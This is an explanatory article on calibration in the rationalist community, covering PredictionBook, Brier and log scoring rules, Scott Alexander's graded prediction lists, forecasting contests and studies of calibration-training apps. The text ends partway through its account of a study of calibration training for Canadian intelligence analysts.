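# Calibration practice in the rationalist community: PredictionBook, public prediction lists and calibration training

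## What is calibration, and how did LessWrong come to practise it?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person gives match how often the predicted events happen. If someone calls a hundred events 70% likely and about seventy of them happen, that person is well calibrated at 70%. Meteorologists and psychologists had studied calibration for decades before members of LessWrong began to practise it as a skill. LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members write down predictions with probabilities and later count how many came true at each probability. Many of them also forecast how advanced AI will develop, so it matters whether skill gained from predicting elections and personal deadlines carries over to questions that are new, slow to resolve and related to one another.

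### From a list of predictions to a plot

A credence is how strongly a person believes something, stated as a probability. In casual talk, "98% sure" often means little more than a strong feeling. Yudkowsky set a stricter standard in an early essay, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, where a person should say 98% only if they could answer a hundred independent questions of equal difficulty and expect to get about two wrong. A person who says 90% and is right seven times in ten is overconfident, meaning their probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the results justify. Yudkowsky also counts the reverse, underconfidence, as a fault. Someone who says 98% a thousand times and is wrong only five times should have been saying 99.5%.

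A single prediction can't show whether someone is well calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% predictions fail one time in ten. Memory is a poor substitute for a written list of predictions. An early PredictionBook user warned in the blog post *Calibrating our Confidence* that people probably remember their accurate predictions and forget the offhand ones that turned out wrong.

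With a written list, a calibration plot takes a few minutes. Keep only the predictions that have resolved, which means that reality has settled them as true or false. Sort them into groups by stated probability. In each group, divide the number that came true by the number of predictions. Then draw one dot per group, with the stated probability along the bottom and the share that came true up the side. Perfect calibration puts every dot on the diagonal. Here is an invented list of fifty:

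| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The 60% dot is on the diagonal and the other two are below it, which indicates overconfidence for predictions above 50%. Beeminder, a company that makes goal-tracking software, describes a worse case, in which things rated 90% likely happened only 55% of the time. For predictions below 50%, overconfidence puts the dot above the diagonal, as when things rated 10% likely happen 30% of the time and the forecaster's estimate was too close to zero.

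When a group contains few predictions, its dot can move a lot by chance. With ten predictions at 60%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see between four and eight come true about nine times in ten, so the first row of the table is almost no evidence either way. The last row is better evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would get fifteen or fewer right out of twenty at 90% only about 4% of the time. Both figures assume that the predictions are independent, and twenty predictions that all depend on one election behave more like a single prediction.

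### Why calibration needs a score beside it

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who became PredictionBook's heaviest user, notes in *Prediction Markets* that a person who knows nothing about a subject can still be well calibrated about it by flipping a coin to choose between two possibilities.

Suppose two people forecast tennis matches. The first picks a winner for each match by tossing a coin, gives that pick a 50% chance, and is right half the time. The second gives each pick a 90% chance and is right nine times in ten. Both are calibrated, but only the second knows anything about tennis. The first lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. If both had to state the chance that the player listed first would win, the coin-tosser would say 50% for every match. The other forecaster would say 90% for some matches and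 10% for others, and the player listed first would win most of the matches given 90%.

The Brier score registers the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of predictions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The coin-tosser has a gap of 0.5 between p and o on every prediction, so the score is 0.25. The other forecaster has nine gaps of 0.1 and one of 0.9, so the score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09.

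The invented list above scores 0.22. If the forecaster had said 70% instead of 80% and 75% instead of 90%, every dot would have been on the diagonal, but the score would have improved only to about 0.21. Most of the gap between that forecaster's score and the tennis expert's comes from discrimination, which adjusting one's confidence cannot improve.

The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

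Log score = (1/N) × Σ log(q)

If the event happened, q is p; if it did not, q is 1 − p. Scores are zero or negative, and nearer zero is better. In base 2, the coin-tosser gets −1 and the tennis expert about −0.47. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A single Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty has no limit. In base 10, a forecaster who gave 10% to what happened loses one point, one who gave 1% loses two, and one who gave 0% loses infinitely many.

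Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state their true credence. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Yudkowsky gives the example of a light that flashes red 60% of the time, and blue and green about 20% each. In each round, a player divides a dollar of play money among the colours and receives the amount they put on the colour that comes up. Dividing it honestly, with 60 cents on red and 20 on each of the others, earns 44 cents a round on average. Putting the whole dollar on red earns an average of 60 cents, so players do better by exaggerating their confidence.

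Squaring the error removes the temptation. If a forecaster's true credence is f and they state p, their expected Brier penalty is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p², which simplifies to (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is zero only when p equals f. The second is the penalty that remains because the forecaster is uncertain, and it comes to 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%, the scores of the two tennis forecasters.

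Yudkowsky preferred the logarithm because the total score does not depend on how the predictions are divided. A player who gives 60% to green on the first flash, and 25% to blue on the second if the first is green, has given 15% to that sequence. Log 0.6 plus log 0.25 equals log 0.15, so the total is the same whether the scorer counts two predictions or one.

### A website and an embarrassing survey

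Yudkowsky (2009) announced PredictionBook on 14 October in *Track your calibration*. The forum's hosts, the software firm Tricycle Developments, had built the site so that people could record predictions and see whether the things they rated at 70% happened seven times in ten. Yudkowsky foresaw two obstacles, coming up with good short-term predictions and continuing when the results were discouraging, "as they probably will be". He thought the main motive would be social, with rationalists challenging each other to go on record. As an example, he said he had been pessimistic about attendance at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology, while Michael Vassar had been accurate.

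Three years later, the community's calibration looked poor in LessWrong's annual survey, run by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who then posted as Yvain. The *2012 survey results* drew on 1,195 responses. Respondents guessed the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the clergyman behind Bayes' theorem, and stated how confident they were that their guess was within 20 years of the correct answer, 1701. Of the 118 people who were around 50% confident, 17% were right, as were 36% of the 33 who were around 80% confident. Across all the confidence bands, about one respondent in six was right, while the average stated confidence was 34%.

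Alexander called the results "atrocious". He hoped that casual visitors had made them worse, so he looked separately at about 210 people who had spent at least two years in the community and had at least 100 karma (points from other users' votes). They did no better, and he wrote that "some remedial time at PredictionBook might be in order".

The evidence was too weak to support that diagnosis. Commenters pointed out that a thousand people answering one question is still a test on one question, and that any question that is harder than it looks will make a whole crowd seem overconfident. This question probably misled people. Bayes' essay was published after his death, when he would have been 62, so anyone who worked backwards from the publication date and imagined a man in his thirties would guess a birth year decades too late. The median guess was 1780, nearly twenty years after Bayes died.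 Alexander also suspected a bad question, since the previous year's results had been encouraging. The respondents did show some discrimination, as the share of right answers rose from 10% among the least confident to 86% among the most confident.

A later edition of the survey asked ten trivia questions, and most of the gap disappeared. Respondents expected to get 4.79 right on average and got 4.40. The direction of the error depended heavily on the question. Respondents were far too confident about the best-selling video game (7% right, 22% average confidence) and not confident enough on a question about a Norse god (87% right, 75% average confidence). The Bayes result is a reason to think respondents could be badly wrong as a group, but it is weak evidence about how well any one of them was calibrated.

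### How PredictionBook worked

Anyone with a free account on PredictionBook could enter a statement, a date by which the answer should be known, and a probability in whole percentage points. Other users could add their own estimates, a feature that Clearer Thinking's *Want to know how often you're right?* (2018) recommended. Predictions were public unless the author made them private. A graph on each user's page compared stated probabilities with results and included a line for perfect calibration. Bellroy, the Australian company that later maintained the site, described the aim as learning to be "only as sure as the facts justify".

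Some design choices affect what readers can learn from the records. Users saw other people's estimates before giving their own, so a good record might reflect skill at using those estimates. The verdict on a prediction applied to everyone who had bet on it, which didn't work for shared entries such as "I will lose 5 pounds", where the outcome could differ for each user. For a time the site displayed an estimate of 1% as "99% against", which led many users to enter their numbers the wrong way round. New members sometimes pressed the buttons that judged a prediction when they meant to estimate its probability.

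The site had hardly any rules about wording, and users did not have to make their predictions clear enough for a third party to judge. Branwen, who entered well over a thousand predictions, found that even beliefs which seemed concrete would "wiggle and squirm" when he tried to phrase them that clearly. "The globe will warm by 1°F", for example, doesn't specify where, by when, or by whose measurements. To fix this, he imagined an equally suspicious reader with opposite politics, then wrote a prediction whose outcome that reader could not dispute without looking foolish. He might, for instance, name the next report of the UN's climate panel as the judge.

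WrongTomorrow, a site for grading pundits, controlled its entries more strictly by having moderators check them. The moderators fell behind, and the owner eventually turned off the server. Branwen copied a number of its predictions into PredictionBook, which kept running for many years after WrongTomorrow closed.

Both of Yudkowsky's obstacles turned out to be real. Branwen reported that the site had not seen much uptake, "though not for the lack of my trying". He thought formulating a precise, checkable and interesting prediction could be the hardest part. He also compared the habit to studying with flashcards, since the work pays off only over years and being wrong is unpleasant in the meantime.

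### The handover to Fatebook

In July 2023 Adam Binks, a developer at the charity Sage, told PredictionBook's maintainers about Fatebook, a site he had built (Binks, 2023, *Notice of related project*). The head of the maintenance team replied that PredictionBook was no longer under active development and that volunteers had contributed all its recent features. Bellroy was moving away from Rails, the software framework underneath the site, and had few developers left who could keep the site up to date. He feared that within a year or so nobody on the team would be able to update it, and that security holes might follow. He had already planned to look for a new maintainer, but now proposed to move the active users to Fatebook, make PredictionBook read-only and archive the project.

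Fatebook could already import PredictionBook records, but imperfectly. PredictionBook let users group predictions under a shared opening, such as "Event X will happen by", followed by a series of dates. The first imports dropped the opening, leaving only the dates. Fatebook also had no access to the date when a user had judged a prediction, so it estimated one from the deadline or the last update. The two developers fixed the first problem within the thread, and PredictionBook began to supply the judgement date. PredictionBook also added a spreadsheet export for people who wanted to analyse their records themselves or take them elsewhere. Bellroy archived the code on 10 January 2024, according to the notice on its *PredictionBook* page. Archiving freezes the code but does not switch off the website.

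Binks designed Fatebook for speed and privacy. A user types a question and a probability, and the site picks up the deadline from phrases such as "by next month". It emails the user when the question is due to be resolved. Predictions are private unless the user shares them, and those who share can hide other people's forecasts until they have given their own. Extensions let users do the same in Google Docs and the chat programs Slack and Discord. Besides a calibration chart, users see their Brier score, which PredictionBook's early users had asked for.

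Fatebook also lets users resolve a question as "ambiguous" instead of yes or no, which is legitimate when the prediction was badly worded. But on a private record the forecaster is the only judge, and can blame an embarrassing miss on the wording without anyone noticing. Other users could object if someone did this with a public prediction on PredictionBook.

Fatebook's users have kept trying to make the habit easier to maintain. *New unofficial Fatebook Android app* introduces a replacement for the mobile site, which the developer built in two weeks with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code after finding the site clunky and the email reminders poor. The app sends a daily reminder to predict something, and the developer wanted logging a prediction to take no more than fifteen seconds.

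## What do the public records of predictions show?

PredictionBook published most of its users' predictions, so outsiders could grade them. In 2021 Charles Dillon, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions. A third of the users made only one prediction. The 76 users with over 100 predictions supplied 68% of the total, so any overall average mostly describes them.

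Those heavy users had much better Brier scores than everyone else:

| Predictions per user | Users | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 0.130 | 47.8% |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 0.133 | 38.8% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 31.2% |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 0.138 | 22.2% |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 0.138 | 11.2% |
| Over 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 5.6% |

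The fourth column gives the Brier score each group could have expected if its probabilities had matched the results. It hardly changes from row to row, so light and heavy users were about equally confident in their predictions, but light users were wrong more often. People who made only one prediction scored barely better than if they had answered 50%.

"Overconfidence" in this table measures how far a group's probabilities should have moved towards 50% to get the best possible Brier score. For the one-time users this is 47.8% of the way, which turns a 90% prediction into 71%. For the heaviest users, a 90% prediction becomes 88%. When Dillon applied these corrections, the one-time users' score improved to 0.220 and the heaviest users' to 0.152, which closed only about a quarter of the gap between them. Most of the heavy users' advantage therefore came from knowing more about their questions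 or from choosing easier ones.

### Did practice help?

Each row of the table contains different people, so the apparent learning curve may not show that individuals improved. Users who forecast badly may have lost interest after a few embarrassing results, which would leave mostly good forecasters in the bottom rows. Dillon therefore followed the same people over time. Among users with over 100 predictions, the average Brier score was 0.153 on the first 50 and 0.156 on the last 50. Their overconfidence rose slightly, from 7.0% to 7.9%.

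Moving on to harder questions would hide any improvement by heavy users, so Dillon scored everyone who had predicted on the same questions. Together, these forecasters scored 0.147 on the heavy users' early questions and 0.156 on the later ones, so the heavy users began slightly behind the field and ended level with it. Dillon was unsure how much to trust such a small difference. The later questions may also have attracted weaker forecasters.

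One reviewer suggested that people might learn most of what they need in their first 10 predictions. Dillon compared the first 10 predictions with the next 40 for everyone who had made at least 50, and the average score improved from 0.159 to 0.153. The average score of everyone who predicted on those questions also improved, from 0.145 to 0.142. He worried that trying several comparisons makes it easier to find an improvement by luck.

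The test was also unlikely to detect learning. When users made their last 50 predictions, they did not yet know the outcomes of many of their first 50. Some had probably practised elsewhere before joining. The data are consistent with a modest benefit from practice, but give little reason to believe in a large one.

### Why distant predictions look accurate

About three quarters of the predictions resolved within a year, but 1,369 were made more than five years ahead. On long-range questions, events happened less often than users expected. Dillon fitted straight lines to half of the data from users with at least 25 predictions. On the line for questions more than five years out, a stated 70% corresponds to about 49% and a stated 30% to about 15%. For questions under a year, the same predictions correspond to 64% and 27%. The long-range lines did not work very well on the other half of the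 data, so they are a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

This error differs from overconfidence, because a user who says 30% about things that happen 15% of the time should have been more confident that they would not happen. Most questions took the form "Will X happen?", and Dillon suspected that users gave too little weight to how rarely such things happen. He had noticed that he was himself reluctant to go below 10% for something that sounded plausible and had years to occur. The same bias appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site with stricter rules for writing questions. Its users' combined forecasts were very well calibrated over periods of up to a year, but over longer periods events happened less often than the forecasts implied.

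Even so, PredictionBook's Brier scores were better on longer-range questions, falling from 0.162 for questions under a year to 0.140 for those over five years. The pseudonymous LessWrong user niplav, whose code Dillon reused, had already found this pattern and separated the two comparisons it combines, one between different questions and the other between early and late forecasts on the same question.

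Some questions are easier to predict than others. Whether a share price will rise tomorrow is close to a coin toss, while whether Britain will abolish its monarchy within ten years is fairly easy. A forecaster will probably score better on the monarchy question even if they can't see ten years ahead. niplav found that later forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate, although the PredictionBook result made sense only after he excluded questions with fewer than ten predictions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere adjusted for difficulty by subtracting each question's average Brier score from the score of each forecast on it. After this adjustment, forecasts made further in advance scored very slightly worse on both sites. The good long-range scores on PredictionBook probably reflect the questions its users chose to ask.

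### Scott Alexander's yearly lists

Alexander began publishing and grading a yearly list of predictions in 2014. The lists cover politics, markets, his blog, his friends and his own life, and grew from 59 predictions in the first year to 108 in 2021. He judges each prediction by how things stood at the end of December and throws out any that proved confusing or depended on a condition that was never met. He hides the wording of many personal predictions, so readers have to trust his verdicts on those.

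Before grading, he flips every prediction below 50%. "Fewer than 100,000 US coronavirus deaths: 10%" becomes a 90% prediction of at least 100,000. Flipping gives him larger groups, but it can hide the tilt that Dillon found. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 80%, of which six come true, and ten at 20%, of which none does. Events happened less often than predicted in both groups. After flipping, sixteen of the twenty predictions at 80% are correct, which looks like perfect calibration.

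The economics website Econlib (2017) reproduced Alexander's 2016 graph, and a reader quoted the tallies in the comments. Alexander's posts *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions* give the results for the other two years below.

| Stated probability | Right in 2016 | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 35 (49%) |
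| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 (89%) |

He also made 20 predictions at 95% or 99% in 2016 and 2021, and all of them came true. Over the three years combined, his 80% and 90% predictions came true about as often as he expected, and his 70% predictions somewhat more often. His 60% predictions came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were 59 of them, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

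One year's results can be a poor guide to how a forecaster should adjust. After Alexander's 2016 results, a commenter at Econlib thought he should raise his confidence by 5 to 10 points on all his predictions. That would have made his 2020 results worse. After 2021, Alexander saw no consistent pattern in his errors and decided not to change much.

### Do 50% predictions mean anything?

In 2015 none of Alexander's three 50% predictions came true, and readers objected to counting them. One was that oil would end the year above $60 a barrel. If he had written that oil would not end the year above $60, he would have expressed the same belief and been right. A 70% prediction doesn't have this problem, because reversing the statement also changes the number to 30%.

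One LessWrong user proposed listing every prediction together with its opposite. Exactly half of the 50% predictions would then come true regardless of the outcomes, so nobody could be badly calibrated at 50%.

Another user thought that 50% predictions could still be impressive. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that Tesla's share price will end the year between $512 and $514. Most people would give that a very low probability, so a forecaster who made many such predictions and was right about half of them would clearly know something. This works only if the forecaster always states the outcome they consider more likely than most people do. Otherwise, someone who knows nothing could reverse half of their statements at random and expect half to come true.

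Alexander kept his 50% predictions but stopped defending them. In his 2019 results, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) reproduced, he agreed that they "don't mean anything" and said he was unsure about some things. The Brier score avoids the dispute because it gives a 50% prediction the same penalty whichever way the forecaster words it.

### How bad was 2020?

Alexander described 2020 as the first year in which he was consistently overconfident, except in his 70% predictions. He made 78 predictions, not counting those at 50% and the handful at 95%. At his stated probabilities, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have expected 59 of the 78 to come true, and 53 did.

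The 80% group had the largest shortfall, with 14 right out of 22, or 64%. If the predictions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 22), or about 8.5 percentage points. The 16-point shortfall is then nearly two standard errors, and a calibrated forecaster would get 14 or fewer right about 6% of the time.

The predictions were not independent, however. Alexander traced most of his mistakes to two errors. He expected the COVID lockdown to end much sooner than it did, and he failed to foresee his dispute with the *New York Times*, whose plan to print his real name led him to take his blog offline. *2020 Predictions* gave a 90% chance that he would work away from home again, 95% that his regular Dungeons & Dragons game would resume, and 80% that he would keep his pre-pandemic work schedule and locations. All three depended heavily on how long the lockdown lasted.

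When predictions tend to succeed or fail together, the standard error is larger. If every pair in a group of n predictions has the same correlation ρ, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For example, even a correlation of 0.1 would raise it from 8.5 to 15 points in a group of 22, and a shortfall of 16 points would then not be unusual.

Alexander also wondered whether an unusual year was a fair excuse for overconfidence. Someone who knows that strange years happen, but not when, must allow for them every year. That person will look slightly underconfident in normal years and very overconfident in strange ones, and the two should balance in the long run. Alexander was about 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020.

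The logic is sound, but it also means that his record is much less informative. If a whole list can go wrong together, seven yearly lists may contain little more evidence about his calibration than seven predictions would. The excuse is also weaker for 2020, because he wrote that list around April, when the pandemic had begun and the San Francisco Bay Area was in lockdown. He was predicting how long a known disruption would last, and he gave a 60% chance that the lockdown would continue past 15 June and a 10% chance that it would last until Election Day.

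### The objection from a professional trader

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who used to bet and price prediction markets for a living, regards calibration as a useful check but a small part of predicting well. Someone who writes their own questions can get a perfect calibration plot without saying anything useful. They can pick statements whose probabilities are obvious, or mix certainties with coin tosses. For example, if half of their 75% predictions are certainties and the other half are coin tosses, about 75% will come true.

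Mowshowitz found a less deliberate example in Alexander's list for 2019, where Alexander gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic field. If one of the four leads, 25% of these predictions come true, so they look well calibrated. But Mowshowitz thought it made no sense to give Biden, a former vice president who led most polls, the same chance as O'Rourke, a congressman who had recently lost a Senate race. The four figures also left only 20% for everyone else. Alexander also gave Donald Trump a 90% chance of remaining president but only a 70% chance of still leading the betting for the Republican nomination. Mowshowitz thought these numbers were hard to reconcile, because Trump had no credible challenger.

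Alexander replied in the LessWrong comments that he agreed with the criticisms of calibration, but most valued predictions where he had no market price to consult, such as whether he would be happier if he left his job. He said calibration was one of the few tests that still worked there. He also doubted that anyone could grade old predictions without being swayed by what happened next. When he wrote the 2019 list, it was unclear whether Biden would run, and his 20% was higher than the market's estimate. Mowshowitz accepted that the market had been foolish and that it was better to predict where no market existed, but still thought 20% was too low.

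Alexander's results support Mowshowitz's view of how much calibration matters. His 78 predictions from 60% to 90% in 2020 have a Brier score of 0.214. If he had replaced each probability with the share of predictions at that level that came true, the score would have improved only to 0.204, so he would have needed better discrimination to do much better. The corresponding scores were 0.160 in 2016 and 0.172 in 2021, but the scores can't be compared directly across years because the questions differed and may have been easier in 2016 and 2021.

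### Scoring everyone on the same questions

The obvious remedy is to have several people forecast the same list. *Scott Alexander 2021 Predictions Market Prices Resolution*, by Simon M, compared forecasts from Alexander, Mowshowitz and prediction markets on part of the 2021 list. Mowshowitz beat Alexander, and the markets beat both. Alexander pointed out in *Grading My 2021 Predictions* that the comparison was slightly unfair to him, because Mowshowitz had seen his numbers first and chosen which ones to adjust. Mowshowitz said that one entry recorded his forecast as 50% when it should have been 20%, and that this had hurt his score badly.

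From 2022, Alexander's readers could compete in a yearly contest with a shared list of questions, so nobody could improve their position by choosing easy ones, and a hard year was equally hard for everyone. According to *Who Predicted 2023?*, about 3,300 people entered the 2023 contest and gave probabilities for 50 questions. In "Blind Mode" they relied on their own knowledge and spent no more than five minutes on each question. Alexander then released all the answers, and 460 people entered "Full Mode", where they could combine the crowd's guesses by any method they liked. Eric Neyman scored the entries with the formula Metaculus uses. The contest has continued, with an edition for 2026.

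Contests can also give people a reason to misstate their probabilities. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in people who want the best expected score, but a contestant may care only about finishing near the top. *Who Predicted 2022* reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth in the 2022 contest, used his pseudonym to admit that he had accepted a slightly worse expected score for a better chance of doing very well.

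Suppose two people both believe that an event is 60% likely, but one forecasts 60% and the other forecasts 90%. The honest forecaster has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, and the one who exaggerates has 0.33. But the event happens six times in ten, and each time it does, the exaggerator gets the better score. In a contest with thousands of entrants, some of those who exaggerate will be lucky on many questions and finish above more accurate forecasters. An entrant's score over several years is therefore better evidence of skill than a high place in a single year.

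Contests also leave out the personal questions that Alexander cared about, since strangers can't judge them. People may be worse at predicting these. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, found in her record of about a thousand predictions that she was less well calibrated about her own behaviour than about other events. This may be because a prediction about oneself can also be a resolution, so someone who writes "90%" beside a plan to exercise may be trying to make it happen. Alexander's results in 2020 were more mixed, as he predicted his own self-improvement decently but his purchases badly, and overestimated how long his friends' relationships would last.

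## Does calibration training work?

Alexander had to wait up to a year to learn whether a prediction had come true, but someone answering trivia questions learns within seconds whether they were right and can answer hundreds in an afternoon. Several people in and around the rationalist community therefore built trivia quizzes to teach calibration, hoping that the practice would also improve judgments about more important questions.

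### The Credence Calibration Game

In spring 2012, Andrew Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia made the Credence Calibration Game for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Players choose between two possible answers to a question and state their credence in the chosen answer as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 99%. The game awards or deducts points and shows players whether they are over- or underconfident at each level.

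The software builds its questions from ranked lists, as Critch explains in *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*. It might take two names from a list of the ten richest people in the world in 2011, tell the player that both were on it, and ask who was richer. The designers didn't want to choose the answers themselves, because players might then try to guess the question-writer's tricks. They avoided true-or-false questions because most random statements about the world are false, and a quiz in which half the statements are true could teach people to believe too much. They also included subjects such as sport, where many players feel they have no idea. Knowing some history or geography can sometimes turn a blind guess into a 60% or 70% one.

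The score for each question is

Score = 100 × log₂(q / 0.5)

where q is the credence the player gave to the correct answer. Someone who says 80% and is right has q = 0.8 and earns 68 points. If they are wrong, q is 0.2 and they lose 132. This is the log score, multiplied by 100 and shifted so that a coin toss earns nothing. The points measure how much the player's answer would have helped someone who began at 50%, in hundredths of a bit of information.

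The last row of this table gives the average score for a player who is right 70% of the time:

| Stated credence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if right | 0 | +26 | +49 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
| Score if wrong | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average if right 70% of the time | 0 | +9 | +12 | +8 | −10 | −100 |

A player who is right 70% of the time and says 70% earns an average of 0.7 × 49 − 0.3 × 74, or about 12 points a question. If the same player says 90%, the average is 0.7 × 85 − 0.3 × 232, a loss of about 10 points. The player knows the same amount in both cases, so the 22-point difference comes entirely from overconfidence.

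Smaller errors are much harder to notice from the score. Saying 80% instead of 70% loses this player only about 4 points a question on average, while each answer adds 68 points or subtracts 132. The player would need roughly 300 questions before the loss could be distinguished from luck (by two standard errors). Counting right answers is quicker, since a 70% success rate on answers rated 80% can be distinguished from luck after about 80 of them. The feedback on over- and underconfidence is therefore probably more useful to a learner than the points.

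### Why doubling the penalty fails

Critch compares the game's scoring rule with simpler ones. Under one of these, every ten percentage points of confidence above 50% earns 10 points if the answer is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. The best strategy is then to say 99% for whichever answer seems likelier, however slight the preference.

A natural repair is to double the penalty, so that each step earns 10 points or costs 20. Critch writes that the best strategy under this rule is to be "very slightly dishonest", but the distortion is actually extreme. Let f be the player's true credence, and let d be the number of percentage points by which their stated credence exceeds 50. They gain d points if they are right and lose 2d if they are wrong, so their expected score is

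f × d − (1 − f) × 2d = d(3f − 2)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on what the player says. If f is above two thirds, that part is positive, so stating more confidence raises the expected score and the player does best by saying 99%. Someone who is 70% sure, for example, expects 2 points for saying 70% and 4.9 for saying 99%. If f is below two thirds, stating more confidence lowers the expected score, so even someone who is 65% sure does best by saying 50%.

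The game's scoring rule penalizes exaggerated confidence more heavily as the stated probability rises. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 26 points to the score for a right answer and 32 to the penalty for a wrong one, while moving from 80% to 90% adds only 17 to the score and 100 to the penalty.

### Why might trivia help with anything else?

It isn't obvious that calibration practice on rich lists improves predictions about elections, but Critch gives a reason to hope it does. Although the events people predict vary enormously, people judge their own certainty by a much smaller set of feelings and rules of thumb, which recur across subjects. On this view, the game trains players to turn a feeling of certainty into a number. Critch imagines a player whose 70% answers are right 80% of the time when the player feels nervous and 40% of the time when the player feels relaxed. Someone who discovered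 this pattern in their own answers could use it on almost any question.

The argument depends on a given feeling being about equally reliable in different subjects, and there is some reason to doubt this. In LessWrong's ten-question survey, the same people were overconfident about the video game and underconfident about the Norse god. If they had learned from the first question to lower all their probabilities, they would have done worse on the second. Critch claimed only "some hope" of improvement in other subjects, and invited social scientists to run the experiment.

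### Open Philanthropy builds an app

Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had to estimate such things as whether a campaign would succeed, or whether a certain kind of advanced AI would arrive within 20 years. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) explained why the organisation was paying developers to build a calibration app. He had practised with an online game, then attended a webinar by Hubbard Decision Research, a firm that sells calibration training. Two other participants in the webinar were "grossly overconfident" on the first set of questions and perfectly calibrated on the last.

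Muehlhauser also cited a review of studies in which feedback improved calibration, and the example of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which had trained its geologists on old exploration files. The geologists reportedly became well calibrated about where they would find oil. This is encouraging evidence for feedback, but they practised on the same kind of question they later faced at work, so it is only weak evidence that training improves calibration on other kinds of question.

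Douglas Hubbard, the head of the training firm, reported that 80% of the more than 1,000 people it had trained achieved perfect calibration on trivia after a few hours. He also claimed that the training predicted better forecasting in real life, citing his own data and at least one controlled trial, which was not randomised. Hubbard had a commercial interest in these results, and his claim about real-life forecasting most needs independent confirmation.

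The finished app, "Calibrate Your Judgment", is free and keeps a record of each user's performance. Open Philanthropy expected many people to find it the most useful free training online, though it thought a developer with more time could make a better one. After complaints, Open Philanthropy removed hundreds of confusing or badly formed questions from the section that asks for numerical ranges.

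Its lead developer, Spencer Greenberg, described the scoring in a separate paper, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018). He found that users were confused when a wrong answer earned points or a right one lost them. Under his "Practical" scoring rule, right answers never lose points, wrong answers never gain any, and a pure guess earns zero. Users can't enter a confidence above 99%, so the best possible score on a question is 10 and the worst is about −57. On two-choice questions, the score equals the Credence Calibration Game's score divided by about 9.9. An 80% answer earns 6.9 points if it is right and loses 13.4 if it is wrong.

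The app uses two other formulas for numerical ranges, and Greenberg acknowledges that neither is a proper scoring rule. He gave up that property so that users would score higher when the true value was near the middle of their range, and would not lose many points for admitting ignorance with a very wide range. He also speculated that people would learn faster from points they could understand at a glance, as a dog learns faster when rewarded within seconds.

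### Two tests with opposite results

The first test found some transfer. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts over 11 weeks in a tournament on American college football. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so this is the kind of result Critch had hoped for.

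The result is fragile because the study was exploratory and matched students only on measured characteristics. Matching cannot correct for differences that the researchers did not measure, such as interest in football or in the tournament, which might well affect a student's forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no earlier study with similar results, and they called theirs a "proof of concept" because the effect was modest.

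*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) then tested Greenberg's rule in two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two large cities had more inhabitants and stated their confidence. One group was a control. A second learned after each question whether they were right, and saw their percentage of right answers after each block. A third received the same feedback plus the Practical score for each answer, and learned after each block how over- or underconfident they had been.

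Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. This was an easier test than the football tournament in one respect, because participants practised on the same kind of question used to measure improvement. People who scored higher on a measure of actively open-minded thinking (roughly, willingness to consider evidence against one's own view) were better calibrated overall but did not improve more.

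The experiments are strong evidence that points and a summary of one's bias don't improve calibration much, at least on this task. They are weaker evidence against calibration courses, which also teach people techniques for choosing a number.

### Did Hubbard's students learn calibration or caution?

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested one such course, Hubbard's own. The Canadian government bought the licences at the normal price, and neither researcher had financial ties to the firm. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took the online course, which lasts three to four hours and includes six practice tests with feedback.

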